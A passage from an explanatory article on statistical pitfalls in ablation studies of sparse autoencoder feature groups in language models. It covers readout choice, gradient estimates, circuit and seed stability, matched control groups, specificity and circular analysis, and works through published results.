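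A common way to keep the ratios stable is to drop prompts with small denominators. Wang's threshold of 0.5 nats for the validation pairs did this, but it removed 40% to 52% of the pairs in each setting. The shares therefore describe only the prompts on which the model responded clearly to the rule.

The safest practice is to report the difference in nats first. If a percentage helps, it should be a ratio of averages, with a bootstrap that recalculates both the numerator and the denominator in every resample.

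### Readouts that disagree

The mean readout and the accuracy can move in opposite directions. When Wang removed both populations from the 410M model on the modular rules, the mean readout fell by 0.14 nats while accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points. The interval for the change in readout was −0.262 to −0.025, so the drop is unlikely to be due to which prompts Wang happened to draw. An example with five invented prompts shows how both changes can be real.

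| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Mean | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout before | −0.1 | −0.2 | +3.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 | 1.14 | 3 of 5 |
| Readout after | +0.1 | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +0.8 | 0.90 | 5 of 5 |

The group made the model more confident on prompts it would have answered correctly anyway, but it also made the model get two close decisions wrong. The mean readout therefore supports the claim that the group favours the correct answer, while accuracy contradicts it. If a paper reports only one of these measures, that choice, perhaps made unintentionally, determines whether the group appears to help or hurt.

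Accuracy also needs a paired analysis. A gain of 8.4 points on 500 prompts is a net increase of 42 correct answers. If 42 answers became correct and none became wrong, the standard error of the gain is about 1.2 points. If 142 became correct and 100 became wrong, it is about 3.1 points, and the ablation changed whether 242 answers were correct, not just 42. Reporting both counts distinguishes these cases and adds only one number.

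A continuous readout usually needs fewer prompts for the main analysis. Miller recommends using next-token probabilities where possible, because they contain no noise from sampling answers. In an example where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this reduces the variance by two thirds compared with grading one sampled answer per question.

### When averages are multiplied too early

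Measuring every member effect takes a separate run for each feature on each prompt, so researchers often estimate them from gradients. To a first approximation, setting a feature to zero changes the readout by −z × g, where z is the feature's activation and g is the readout's sensitivity to it, meaning the change in the readout per unit of activation. It is tempting to save more work by averaging activations and sensitivities separately and multiplying the two averages. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, set out what this leaves out:

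average effect = −(average z × average g) − covariance of z and g

The covariance is positive if the feature tends to be more active on prompts where the output is more sensitive to it, and negative if it tends to be less active on those prompts. It can be the larger of the two terms, especially for features that are rarely active.

Suppose a feature is active on one prompt in ten, with an activation of 5 and a sensitivity of 0.4. On the other nine prompts it is inactive, and the sensitivity is −0.05. The average activation is 0.5 and the average sensitivity is −0.005, so multiplying the averages and flipping the sign, because the feature is being removed, gives an estimated effect of +0.0025. The true average of the first-order effects is −(5 × 0.4) / 10 = −0.2. The estimate is 80 times too small and has the wrong sign because the negative sensitivities on the nine inactive prompts, where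 there is nothing to remove, slightly outweigh the positive one on the active prompt.

The shortcut of multiplying the average change in activation by the average gradient fails for mean ablation. If the replacement value is the feature's average over the same prompts, the average change in activation is zero, so the product is zero whatever the feature does. The average first-order effect then equals the covariance between the change in activation and the gradient.

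Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, using one sparse autoencoder per model and eleven tasks such as capitals, antonyms and simple arithmetic. For a substantial share of the features they selected, the covariance term was larger than the product of the averages. Gradient estimates made separately for each prompt predicted the sign of the effect of ablating a single feature in 91 to 97% of cases where the ablation had any effect. A linear probe, which regresses the output on the feature's activation, predicted the right sign in only 17 to 35%.

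That comparison overstates how misleading correlations are. The probe used only the last token position, where many of the features were never active. It therefore predicted no change for them, and the scoring counted this as a wrong sign. The gradient predicted the effect of steering closely up to about the feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that strength the actual response differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Since researchers often steer groups at large multiples of that activation, a gradient estimate can help them choose what to ablate but cannot replace the ablation.

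Multiplying activation by sensitivity on each prompt and then averaging includes the covariance, and it needs the same number of model runs as multiplying the averages. ADAG already computes its output profiles this way.

### How stable are the groups themselves?

A standard error for the joint effect treats the group's members as fixed. If the researcher used data to choose the members, a new set of prompts could change both the members and the effect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much this matters for circuit discovery, in which an algorithm scores every connection between components and keeps the most important ones.

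They first computed exact scores by patching one connection at a time in GPT-2 small. For a typical connection, the score's standard deviation across prompts was about half its mean. When they used edge attribution patching, a fast gradient-based estimate of the same score, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

They describe the effect of a connection as a volatile random variable, but its average can be precise even when single prompts differ a lot. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independent prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean. Small errors matter more in the next step, where a cut-off on the scores determines group membership, because a connection just above the cut-off on one set of prompts can easily fall just below it on another.

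To measure this second step, they ran the whole discovery procedure on 100 resampled datasets and compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index. This index is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have ten connections each and share eight, the index is 8/12, or 0.67. The averages are taken over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

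| Source of the new dataset | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling of the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Méloux and colleagues take the low index under resampling as a sign that circuits depend heavily on which prompts are in the dataset. But sampling noise alone does not explain why new prompts gave more stable circuits than resampling did, since two entirely new datasets should differ at least as much as two resamples of one dataset of the same size. The paraphrase row also leaves out one of the three tasks, subject-verb agreement, so its averages are not strictly comparable with the others.

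Analytic choices had an even larger influence. For one of the Llama models, the researchers varied the scoring method, the way of combining scores over prompts and the replacement value. On a task where the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt, the seven combinations gave circuits of 10 to 33 connections, and one circuit's overlap with the most typical one was only 0.086. Six of the seven had almost the same error, 0.19 or 0.20. Quite different sets of connections therefore did equally well on the same test, as the human and automatic groups did in the Dallas experiments.

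As a tentative guideline, they suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two groups of ten features would need to share at least nine to exceed 0.8. The index weights all connections equally, so a group could fail this standard because its trivial connections changed, even if its vital ones stayed the same. Their experiments covered only three simple tasks and one family of discovery methods. But researchers can check any automatic grouping rule this way, by running it on resampled prompts and reporting how much the group's membership changes.

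### A new dictionary from another seed

Even a group that is stable across prompts may be specific to one sparse autoencoder. Training starts from random values set by a seed, and a different seed produces a different dictionary of features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether ablating a feature has the same effect as ablating its closest counterpart in a dictionary trained from another seed. The models were vision encoders, which turn an image into a list of vectors, so the numbers may not transfer to language models.

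In each of three settings, Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer with different seeds and drew 128 features from each. An algorithm matched every feature one-to-one with a feature in each of the other four dictionaries, so that the matched decoder vectors pointed in directions as similar as possible overall. That gave 640 features and 2,560 pairs. Li then ablated each member of a pair separately and calculated

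output error = sum of ‖second change − first change‖² / sum of ‖first change‖²

where a change is the difference that an ablation makes to the encoder's whole output, and the sums run over 500 images. Summing before dividing keeps a single image with a tiny effect from dominating the ratio. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, a limit Li set before measuring these settings.

| Setting | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed with all four other seeds, of 640 |
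|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

The test was hard to pass by chance. When Li matched the features with those of autoencoders whose decoder vectors stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed.

In the first setting, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder vectors were both closely aligned still failed, so similar directions were not enough to pass. Feature splitting does not seem to explain the failures. When Li replaced the single match with up to eight features chosen to imitate the original, the number of passes stayed at 304. A weighted sum of all the features in the second dictionary raised it only to 345. Most of the features tested in this setting had no good substitute in the second dictionary, whether a single feature or a group.

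Li's intervals also show why the choice of resampling unit matters. For the first setting, treating the 2,560 pairs as independent would give a 95% interval of about 10.6% to 13.1%. Li instead resampled features, keeping each feature's four pairs together, and got 9.6% to 14.2%, which is nearly twice as wide. As Li points out, this interval still holds the five trained autoencoders fixed, so it excludes variation between seeds. An interval over seeds would have to use the autoencoder as the unit. Comparisons among the five autoencoders overlap in the same way as those among the 50 states, with a tenth as many units.

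A study of a "Texas" group normally uses only one public dictionary. It can show that removing the group's features changes the model's output. To claim that the model itself contains a "Texas" unit with those boundaries, researchers would need to rerun the grouping rule on at least one more dictionary and find a similar joint effect.

### A reporting template

The entries below use the worked example and its two templates. The example's gaps would have to be filled before anyone could rely on the result.

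| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Group | A, B and C; 3 features from one dictionary |
| Intervention | All three set to zero, reconstruction error added back |
| Readout | Log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a fixed alternative, in nats |
| Sample | 4 prompts from 2 templates |
| Mean joint effect | −0.15; standard deviation across prompts 0.07 |
| Standard error | 0.035 over prompts, 0.05 over templates |
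| Member effects | −0.30, −0.20, +0.40; standard deviation across features 0.38 |
| Interaction | −0.05; standard error over prompts 0.020 |
| Accuracy | Not measured; give the answers that became correct and those that became wrong |
| Stability of membership | Not measured; give the Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples |
| Training seeds | 1 |

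## Comparing the group with control groups

If ablating the "Texas" group lowers the readout by 3 nats, a researcher needs to know what ablating a different group of similar features would have done before treating this as evidence about Texas, because a large enough intervention disturbs a model whatever it targets. Birardi and Paulo made this kind of comparison in their swap experiments, which suppress the features for one answer and amplify those for another. They repeated the swaps with random features in place of the labelled ones. At the same default strength, random features removed the original answer in 83% of runs on US states, compared with 93% for the labelled features. The corresponding figures were 88% and 64% on books, 87% and 64% on products, and 74% and 38% on paintings. Random features therefore removed the original answer more often in three of the four subject areas, though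 they almost never produced the new one.

### Any effect, or more than comparable groups

Geneticists met this problem when they began to test groups of genes. In a typical experiment, researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in sick and healthy people, then test whether the activity of a group of genes with a shared function differs between the two. *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) distinguishes two null hypotheses for such a test. The self-contained null hypothesis is that no gene in the group differs between the sick and the healthy. The competitive null hypothesis is that genes in the group differ no more often than genes outside it.

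We can ask whether ablating a feature group changes the readout at all (the self-contained question), or whether it changes the readout more than ablating comparable groups does (the competitive question).

Goeman and Bühlmann recommend self-contained tests because they have more power, give the same result as an ordinary single-gene test when the group has one member, and can be applied to the set of all genes, which leaves no other genes for comparison. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis*, a later review, also reports greater power for self-contained methods. But Goeman and Bühlmann concede that such a test can be too powerful, because almost every group may come out significant when many genes differ, as they do between cancerous and normal tissue.

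Any active feature adds something to the residual stream, so ablating it will usually change the output a little, and a test with enough prompts will detect the change. A self-contained test, which checks whether ablating the group has a net effect, is still a sensible first step. But it is poor evidence that the group matters more than its neighbours, which is how most readers interpret a reported effect.

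Goeman and Bühlmann's stronger objection is that many competitive tests treat each gene as an independent observation, although the expression levels of genes with a shared function tend to rise and fall together. They simulated 10,000 genes in 20 subjects, with 100 groups of 100 genes and no real differences. A standard competitive test with an intended false positive rate of 0.1% had an actual rate of 0.06% when the genes were independent, 4.9% when genes in the same group had a correlation of 0.5, and 9.7% when the correlation was 0.7.

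Feature groups invite the same mistake, because grouping rules choose features for being alike. A researcher who compares the member effects of 21 "Texas" features with those of 500 other features, and counts each feature as one observation, will probably get a p-value that is far too small. It is safer to ask the competitive question with prompts as the unit:

excess effect on prompt p = joint effect of the group on p − average joint effect of the control groups on p

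The mean of this difference, with a standard error over prompts or templates, shows whether the group would beat these controls on new prompts.

A second, separate check is the group's rank among the controls. If its effect is larger than that of all m control groups, the p-value is 1/(m + 1), the smallest this ranking can give. That is 4.8% with 20 control groups, and reaching 1% takes 99 control groups. The comparison also assumes that the group differs from its controls only in the property under test. Members of a real group resemble each other more than random features do, so their effects are more likely to have the same direction and add up. Members of other groups formed by the same rule on the same prompt also resemble each other, so those groups are a useful second set of controls.

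### Matching the controls

Controls can be more or less strict. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Controls match the group in | Explanation ruled out | Explanation still open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | Removing any 21 features would do this | The group is in layers where any change has a large effect |
| Layers | Removing any 21 features from these layers would do this | The group's features are more active than most |
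| Activation frequency and strength | Removing this much activity from these layers would do this | The group is on a main route to the output, whatever it represents |
| Total influence on the output | Removing anything this influential would do this | The group differs from its controls in some property that nobody matched |

For sparse autoencoder features, a control group matched only on the number of features is almost no control. Nearly all features in a dictionary are inactive on any given token, so removing 21 features drawn at random will usually change nothing. Matching the layers has the same weakness unless the researcher draws only from features active on the prompt.

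The control in the third row is a reasonable minimum for an ablation study. For each member of the group, the researcher lists the features outside the group that are in the same layer, active on the same prompts, and similar to that member in how often and how strongly they are active. The researcher then draws one feature from each list to form a control group, and repeats the draw to form as many control groups as needed. Some members, especially very strong ones, will have no close match, and the researcher should report how many. Hoang and colleagues used similar controls for their pointer-like groups.

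Matching on influence, as in the fourth row, needs more care. An influence score estimates how much a feature contributes to the model's answer. If a control group has the same total influence on "Austin" as the "Texas" group, ablating either should make "Austin" less likely by about the same amount, so a tie would not be evidence against the label. Matching on influence makes sense when the test measures something else, such as whether a swap produces the particular capital that the label predicts.

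Removing a larger group of features doesn't always have a larger effect. In one experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026, *Decodability is Not Causality*) removed features cumulatively from a ranked list. The share of changed answers rose to 31% after 96 features, then fell to 10% after all 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed in the opposite direction. A comparison at only one group size could have missed the peak.

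### Equal numbers, unequal effects

Tiwari and colleagues tested a common way of choosing features, which is to pick those that line up best with a linear probe. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, trained to read off some property, in this case whether a statement is true. A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the same information, so they asked whether the features chosen this way are the ones that drive the model's answers.

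The model was instructed to answer deceptively and given factual statements to judge "True" or "False" while sets of 16 autoencoder features at layer 20 were ablated. The figures are averages over five runs of 600 statements each.

| How they chose the 16 features | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of the decoder vector with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
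| Sensitivity of the answer to the feature (gradient) | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Contribution to the probe, taking activation into account | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

All four chosen sets changed many more answers than the random sets did. Someone who had tested only the probe-aligned features could have reported that they change more than seven times as many answers as random features do. But the random sets barely affected the probe or the model's next-token probabilities, probably because most of their features were inactive. Comparing the chosen sets with each other is more informative, and the probe-aligned features do poorly in that comparison. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the features that ranked high on both lists, yet changed half as many answers, so the amount removed cannot explain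 the difference.

The gradient ranking did no better, probably because Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the gradient alone, so the list could include inactive features, which have nothing to remove. The best-performing set took account of activation, and removing it changed close to 18.1% of answers, the share that changed when they removed the probe's whole direction.

The ordering also held when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Answers changed 12.2% of the time for features high on both rankings, 8.5% for probe-aligned features outside the model's top-ranked ones, and 1.0% for random features. All of this comes from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

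When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 features that ranked high on both lists, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. They take this consistency as a sign that the features are causal. However, much of it comes from the starting point, because the unaltered model had answered "True" on 710 of the 800 statements. The removal changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" answers. The remaining difference would fit features that represent truth, but also features that simply promote the word "True".

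### Features that match but never activate

A comparison is also meaningful only if the group is capable of showing an effect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy network where the true features are known. The network had to store 32 features in 8 dimensions and kept 22 of them. Bal trained sparse autoencoders on the network and counted a true feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some decoder vector was at least 0.90.

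Many of the recovered features were causally inert, meaning that the matching autoencoder feature was never active when the true feature was present, so ablating it did nothing. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 recovered features were inert, compared with 17 of the 22 in a deliberately poor one. In a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, only 7 of 83 concepts met the standard for recovery, and one of the seven was inert. Seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate for real models, and Bal presents the toy figures as a calibration for an easy case.

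Part of the explanation is that a network short of dimensions may store two features as opposite directions on one line. A single decoder vector then matches both if the researcher ignores the sign. But the encoder passes only positive values, so the autoencoder feature is active for one of the pair and inactive for the other. A researcher can still steer the other by subtracting the decoder vector. In five such pairs, Bal found ablation effects of exactly zero alongside highly specific steering effects.

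A researcher who chose "Texas" features by their decoder vectors could therefore ablate them, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that Texas plays no part in the answer. Recording each feature's activation on the test prompts would catch the error before any ablation. In the GPT-2 test, a few decoder vectors were also the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so the researcher should compare a vector's match to the chosen concept with its matches to other concepts.

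### Specificity

Intervening on a feature group can affect the intended output more than intervening on any control group does, but also disrupt other outputs. Specificity compares the effect on the intended output with the effect on outputs that should stay the same if the group's label is right.

Testing the group on an unrelated output is a harder test when the group's features are active on the prompt. For the "Texas" group, "The opposite of hot is" is too easy a test, because the features are presumably inactive there and ablating them removes nothing. "She moved from Dallas to Paris, the capital of" is harder, because the "Texas" features may well be active, but the answer "France" should not depend on them.

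Specificity needs controls too, since some prompts are easier to disturb than others. In this invented example, the effects are in nats.

| | Dallas prompt | Paris prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" group | −3.0 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| Average of the control groups | −1.8 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Excess over the controls | −1.2 | −0.1 | −1.1 |

The group's effect is 2.6 nats larger on the Dallas prompt, but the control groups' effect is also 1.5 nats larger, so only 1.1 nats of the difference are specific to the "Texas" features.

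Papers often give specificity as a ratio instead. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, did so for Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on the gene activity of millions of single cells. Their tokens are genes rather than words. Kendiukhov trained sparse autoencoders on both models and annotated each feature with the biological functions shared by the 20 genes on which it was most active. He then ablated 50 annotated features in each model, one at a time, and calculated

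specificity ratio = |average change at genes with the annotated function| / |average change at all other genes|

A ratio of 1 means that the ablation affected both kinds of gene equally. The median ratio was 2.36 in Geneformer, where 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. In scGPT, the median was 0.98, and no feature had a ratio above 2.

scGPT's apparent failure, a ratio of 0.98, may reflect unnatural inputs more than unspecific features. Kendiukhov cautions that the model ran with every gene's activity set to a placeholder value of 1, because the extraction step had not kept the real values.

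The Geneformer ratios also need qualifying, because a high ratio can come from a small effect. Removing the feature with the highest ratio, 114.5, changed the annotated genes by −0.208 and the others by +0.002. Removing another feature changed the annotated genes by −2.799, over 13 times as much, but its ratio is only 7.6 because the other genes changed by −0.367. The summary figure also depends on how it is calculated. Across the 50 features, the median ratio is 2.36, the mean ratio is 8.98, and dividing the average change in the annotated genes by the average change in the others gives 23. Finally, the denominator averages signed changes, so large rises and falls in the other genes can cancel and make the disturbance look small or absent.

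The way the feature is annotated is another reason to expect a ratio above 1. The annotation comes from the genes on which the feature is most active, and zeroing a feature has no direct effect at genes where it is inactive. The effect would therefore be somewhat concentrated on the annotated genes even if the annotation were biologically meaningless. A better comparison would use genes on which the feature is equally active but which lack the annotated function. Kendiukhov reports neither this comparison nor one with random features.

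### The swap experiments

Birardi and Paulo's swaps have a built-in test of specificity, because only one answer counts as a success. To swap Ohio for Texas, they multiply the Ohio features by −2 and the Texas features by 20, let the model continue the sentence, and count a success if "Austin" appears in the output. They do this for states and their capitals, book characters and their authors, products and the founders of the companies that make them, and paintings and the first names of their painters. The full dataset has 44,596 interventions.

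The labelled features for each entity fall into three fields. For Dallas, these are the input (the city), the intermediate step (the state) and the answer (the capital). For every pair, Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of one, two or three fields. When a swap failed, they also searched for a better amplification strength, first over seven values from 0.1 to 20 and then with six finer steps.

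They used two kinds of control:

- Random controls had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled set and came from outside all the labelled groups. Each pair had three random draws, and the best one counted.
- Influence-matched controls took the most influential features in the graph, whatever their labels, until their total influence equalled that of the best labelled set.

Both kinds had the same search over strengths. The table gives the percentage of pairs with a hit.

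| | US states | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 2,450 | 90 | 132 | 90 |
| Labelled, all three fields, strength 20 | 31.4 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 4.4 |
| Labelled, best of seven combinations, strength 20 | 69.8 | 76.7 | 41.7 | 13.3 |
| Labelled, best of seven, with strength search | 72.8 | 77.8 | 41.7 | 18.9 |
| Random, best of three, with strength search | 0.7 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
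| Influence-matched, with strength search | 4.2 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The headline rates are 72.8%, 77.8%, 41.7% and 18.9%. The rates at the single default setting are much lower, but they still exceed the 4.6%, 0.0%, 0.5% and 0.0% for individual random draws at that setting.

If the scoring was the same throughout, the 4.6% figure for states must be wrong, because the best of three draws cannot have a lower hit rate than the average single draw. Elsewhere in the appendix, Birardi and Paulo give 0.2% for the random controls before the strength search. Even with the 4.6% figure, the labelled features lead by 27 percentage points on states.

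The comparison with influential features is convincing for three of the four subjects. On states, there were 1,686 pairs where only the labelled features succeeded and five where only the influential ones did. The exception is paintings, where the comparison covers just 56 of the 90 pairs. Only the labelled features succeeded on eight of those 56, and only the influential ones on three, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.23).

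Neither control differs from the labelled features only in meaning. Birardi and Paulo matched the random sets to the labelled features in number and layer, but not in activation strength or influence. The influence-matched sets have the same total influence but contain fewer features, and the number itself may matter. When Facebook was the target, amplifying the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features did not produce the founder's name at any strength up to 200, but amplifying all 67 did. A control matched in number, layer and influence together would show whether the labels add anything beyond these properties.

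The controls also helped to judge readouts. Birardi and Paulo had considered counting how often the target's score rose above its normal level at any point in the output. Among swaps that initially lowered the scores of both answers, this happened on states in 92% of cases with labelled features and 29% with random ones. On books the figures were 92% and 89%. Because the measure hardly distinguished labelled features from random ones on books, they stopped using it as a main result.

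Most of the increase from the default rates to the headline rates comes from choosing among the seven combinations, and very little comes from the strength search. Some of this increase plausibly arises because the input features mainly represent what the prompt mentions, so amplifying them can interfere with the answer. Using only the intermediate and answer fields for every pair, at strength 20, gives 43.6% on states, 66.7% on books and 34.1% on products, but only 1.1% on paintings. These rates don't depend on choosing a combination or strength for each pair, but Birardi and Paulo identified this rule from the same results.

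The rest of the increase comes from choosing the best combination separately for each pair, which raises the hit rate even if the combinations differ only by luck. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of seven would succeed 30% of the time, and at least one of three 14% of the time. The random controls had three attempts rather than seven, and the influence-matched controls had only one set of features.

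The attempts to change 49 other states' capitals to Austin show how much this can matter. They succeeded for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. In an early version, Birardi and Paulo also divided the most influential Dallas features into fields and tried them in every combination. The top 21, 100 and 200 features then succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of the states, so the largest set did as well as the automatic groups. When they amplified each set as a whole, the rates fell to 6%, 12% and 2%.

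They discarded the early version because it used the automatic labels to divide the influential features into fields. That objection is fair, since the control was meant to work without labels, and about 90% of the top 21 features belonged to the labelled groups anyway. But the later version removed both the labels and the seven attempts, so it cannot show whether the labels or the attempts had raised the success rate.

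One control did include all seven combinations and the strength search. It used the human annotator's features with shuffled names, which the main text calls a random control, and it succeeded for none of the 49 states. This is the best evidence that searching alone does not produce hits, although the features it selected had lower influence. A stronger version would divide influence-matched random features into three arbitrary fields, each with as many features as the corresponding field in the labelled set, and run the same search on all seven combinations.

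## How groups chosen after the results mislead

When researchers try seven combinations of features and keep whichever one changes the model's answer, they are choosing the group based on the result. They can do the same less visibly when they choose a group's members, name it, set the number of clusters or decide which groups to report. Using the same data to choose a group and to test it is called circular analysis. It makes effects look larger and more certain than they are, and it can make them appear where there are none.

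The chance variation in measured effects comes from the choice of prompts. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same prompt, so an ablation has almost no measurement error. But a feature can help on some questions about capitals and hurt on others, with an average effect of zero over all such questions. On any 100 of them, its average effect will be slightly above or below zero. A researcher who selects features by these averages is partly selecting for the peculiarities of those 100 questions.

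### Choosing members by their effect

Suppose a researcher ablates 200 features one at a time. None of them has a true average effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05 nats. The researcher keeps the ten features with the most negative estimates and calls them the group that supports the answer. In a normal distribution, the most extreme 5% on one side lie 2.06 standard deviations from the mean on average, so the ten features have an average effect of about

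−2.06 × 0.05 = −0.10 nats

If the errors are independent, the naive standard error of this average is 0.05 / √10, or 0.016, so the average is more than six standard errors from zero. This standard error is naive because the formula assumes that the researcher picked the ten features without looking at their estimates. If the features' effects are additive, ablating all ten together on the same prompts would lower the readout by one nat. On fresh prompts, the average effect and the joint effect would both be about zero.

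Using more prompts makes the false effect smaller but no less significant. With four times as many prompts, the group's average shrinks to −0.05 and its naive standard error to 0.008, so the average is still over six standard errors from zero. Choosing from more features makes the false effect larger. The ten most negative of 1,182 features, the number in the Dallas graph, would average about −0.14.

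The errors are often correlated, because the researcher ablates every feature on the same prompts and an unusually sensitive prompt can affect many of the errors. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the ten chosen features would average about 0.07 nats below the mean of all 200, with a standard error of 0.037. The group's average would then be about two standard errors from zero, which is still enough to mislead.

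Selection also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the 200 true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the standard error of each estimate. The ten most negative estimates would average −0.15, but those features' true effects would average only −0.07. The group does support the answer, but only about half as strongly as it seems to.

The standard error gives a rough idea of how large an apparent effect selection alone can produce. Among 200 features with no true effect, the most extreme estimate would average only 0.14 nats from zero, so selection cannot account for a feature whose ablation has a 3-nat effect. Small effects, or effects measured on only a few prompts, deserve much more suspicion.

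### Splitting a set by the sign of the effect

A researcher could also divide the same 200 features into those with negative estimates and those with positive ones. A normal variable is on average 0.80 standard deviations from its mean, so the halves would average about −0.04 and +0.04 nats. If the errors are independent, each half's average has a naive standard error of 0.005 and appears to be eight standard errors from zero. The split would thus produce a "supporting" group and a "suppressing" group from noise alone.

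This mistake is tempting because groups with opposing effects do occur, such as Wang's writers and cancellers. The effects of Wang's groups kept their signs on held-out prompts, while the two halves of the invented set would both have average effects of about zero on such prompts.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes a similar case with biological neurons. An intervention leaves a population's average firing rate unchanged, but the researchers notice that some neurons fire more and others less. They then divide the neurons by their activity before the intervention and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. This can happen in pure noise, because a neuron that was unusually quiet by chance in one measurement tends to be less quiet in the next.

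The equivalent for features would be to pick those most active on the Dallas prompt and report that they are less active on the Oakland prompt. Many would be less active even if they had nothing to do with either city, because the researcher chose them for their high activity on the Dallas prompt.

### Naming a group after seeing what it does

Suppose a researcher ablates an unnamed group and records how the score of each of the 50 state capitals changes. If the group has no average effect on any of them and the 50 estimates are independent, the most negative estimate will average about 2.25 standard errors below zero. The chance that at least one capital passes a one-sided test at the 5% level is 92%. If the most negative estimate is Denver's, the researcher might name the group "say Denver" because of it, then support the name by using the same estimate to report that ablating the group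 makes "Denver" less likely.

If researchers can rename a group after each result, the name is also hard to refute. Birardi and Paulo suggest that their "Kansas" group encodes Kansas cities in general. This is a sensible hypothesis, but the swaps that prompted it cannot confirm it. Researchers would need to test a new prediction, for example that the same features promote "Wichita" on a question about the largest city in Kansas.

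### Adjusting the groups until the picture is clear

Clustering methods require the researcher to choose the number of clusters, and Arora and colleagues set theirs by hand. Suppose a researcher tries 8, 16, 32 and 64 clusters and ablates every cluster, for a total of 120 tests. If no cluster had a true effect, about six would still pass at the 5% level, and the researcher could keep whichever clustering gave the most convincing results.

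Dropping members from a group misleads in the same way. Suppose a group has 20 features with no true effects and the same standard error of 0.05. The researcher looks more closely at features whose ablation seems to help the correct answer, and excludes each one for responding to punctuation or having confusing example texts. About ten features remain, averaging −0.04. If their effects add up, the joint effect is −0.4 nats, about two and a half naive standard errors from zero. Each exclusion may have been defensible on its own, but the result is biased because the researcher didn't examine the features with the expected sign as closely.

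Merging gives the researcher similar freedom. If researchers see the effects first, then merge groups with similar effects and separate those with different ones, they will get a diagram in which every group has a clear role.

Some adjustment of groups is normal, and whether it is circular depends on when it happens. On the 15 graphs with human annotations, the language model's final review in Patel and colleagues' method reduced the average number of groups from 11.1 to 8.3 and the number of grouped features from 250 to 208. The coherence scores hardly changed, with feature detection rising from 92.3% to 93.4% and text detection from 82.1% to 83.2%. A reader could not have told from these scores that the number of groups had fallen by about a quarter. But the model made these changes from written descriptions, without access to any ablation results, so it could not have selected for favourable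 ones.

### Many analyses and few reports

A study may also offer a choice of five grouping rules, four readouts and three kinds of ablation, which makes 60 combinations. If there is no true effect and the 60 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95^60 = 0.95

The combinations are rarely independent, because they use the same model and usually the same prompts. The next table assumes two-sided tests and normally distributed estimates with the same correlation between every pair.

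| Correlation between tests | Chance of at least one false positive in 60 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | about 66% |
| 0.9 | about 20% |
| 1 | 5% |

Correlation between tests lowers the chance of getting any false positives, but the expected number stays at three. When the tests are highly correlated, there are usually no false positives and occasionally dozens. A researcher who finds that 40 of the 60 combinations agree may therefore mistake what is mostly one chance result, counted 40 times, for strong confirmation.

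Leaving out the groups that failed causes a related problem. Suppose a researcher tests 40 groups, of which four have a real effect, using a test that detects a real effect 80% of the time and wrongly passes 5% of the groups without one. On average, 3.2 of the four real groups will pass, along with 1.8 of the other 36. A paper that presents only the groups that passed will contain about five, and more than a third of them will have no real effect. Readers can't allow for this unless they know about the other 35.

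Researchers can choose groups after seeing the results without meaning to mislead anyone. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how researchers can alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they lose track of which came first. An interpretability researcher who explores a graph in an interactive viewer, steers a few features, regroups them and tries again can lose track in much the same way.

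### The warning from brain imaging and psychology

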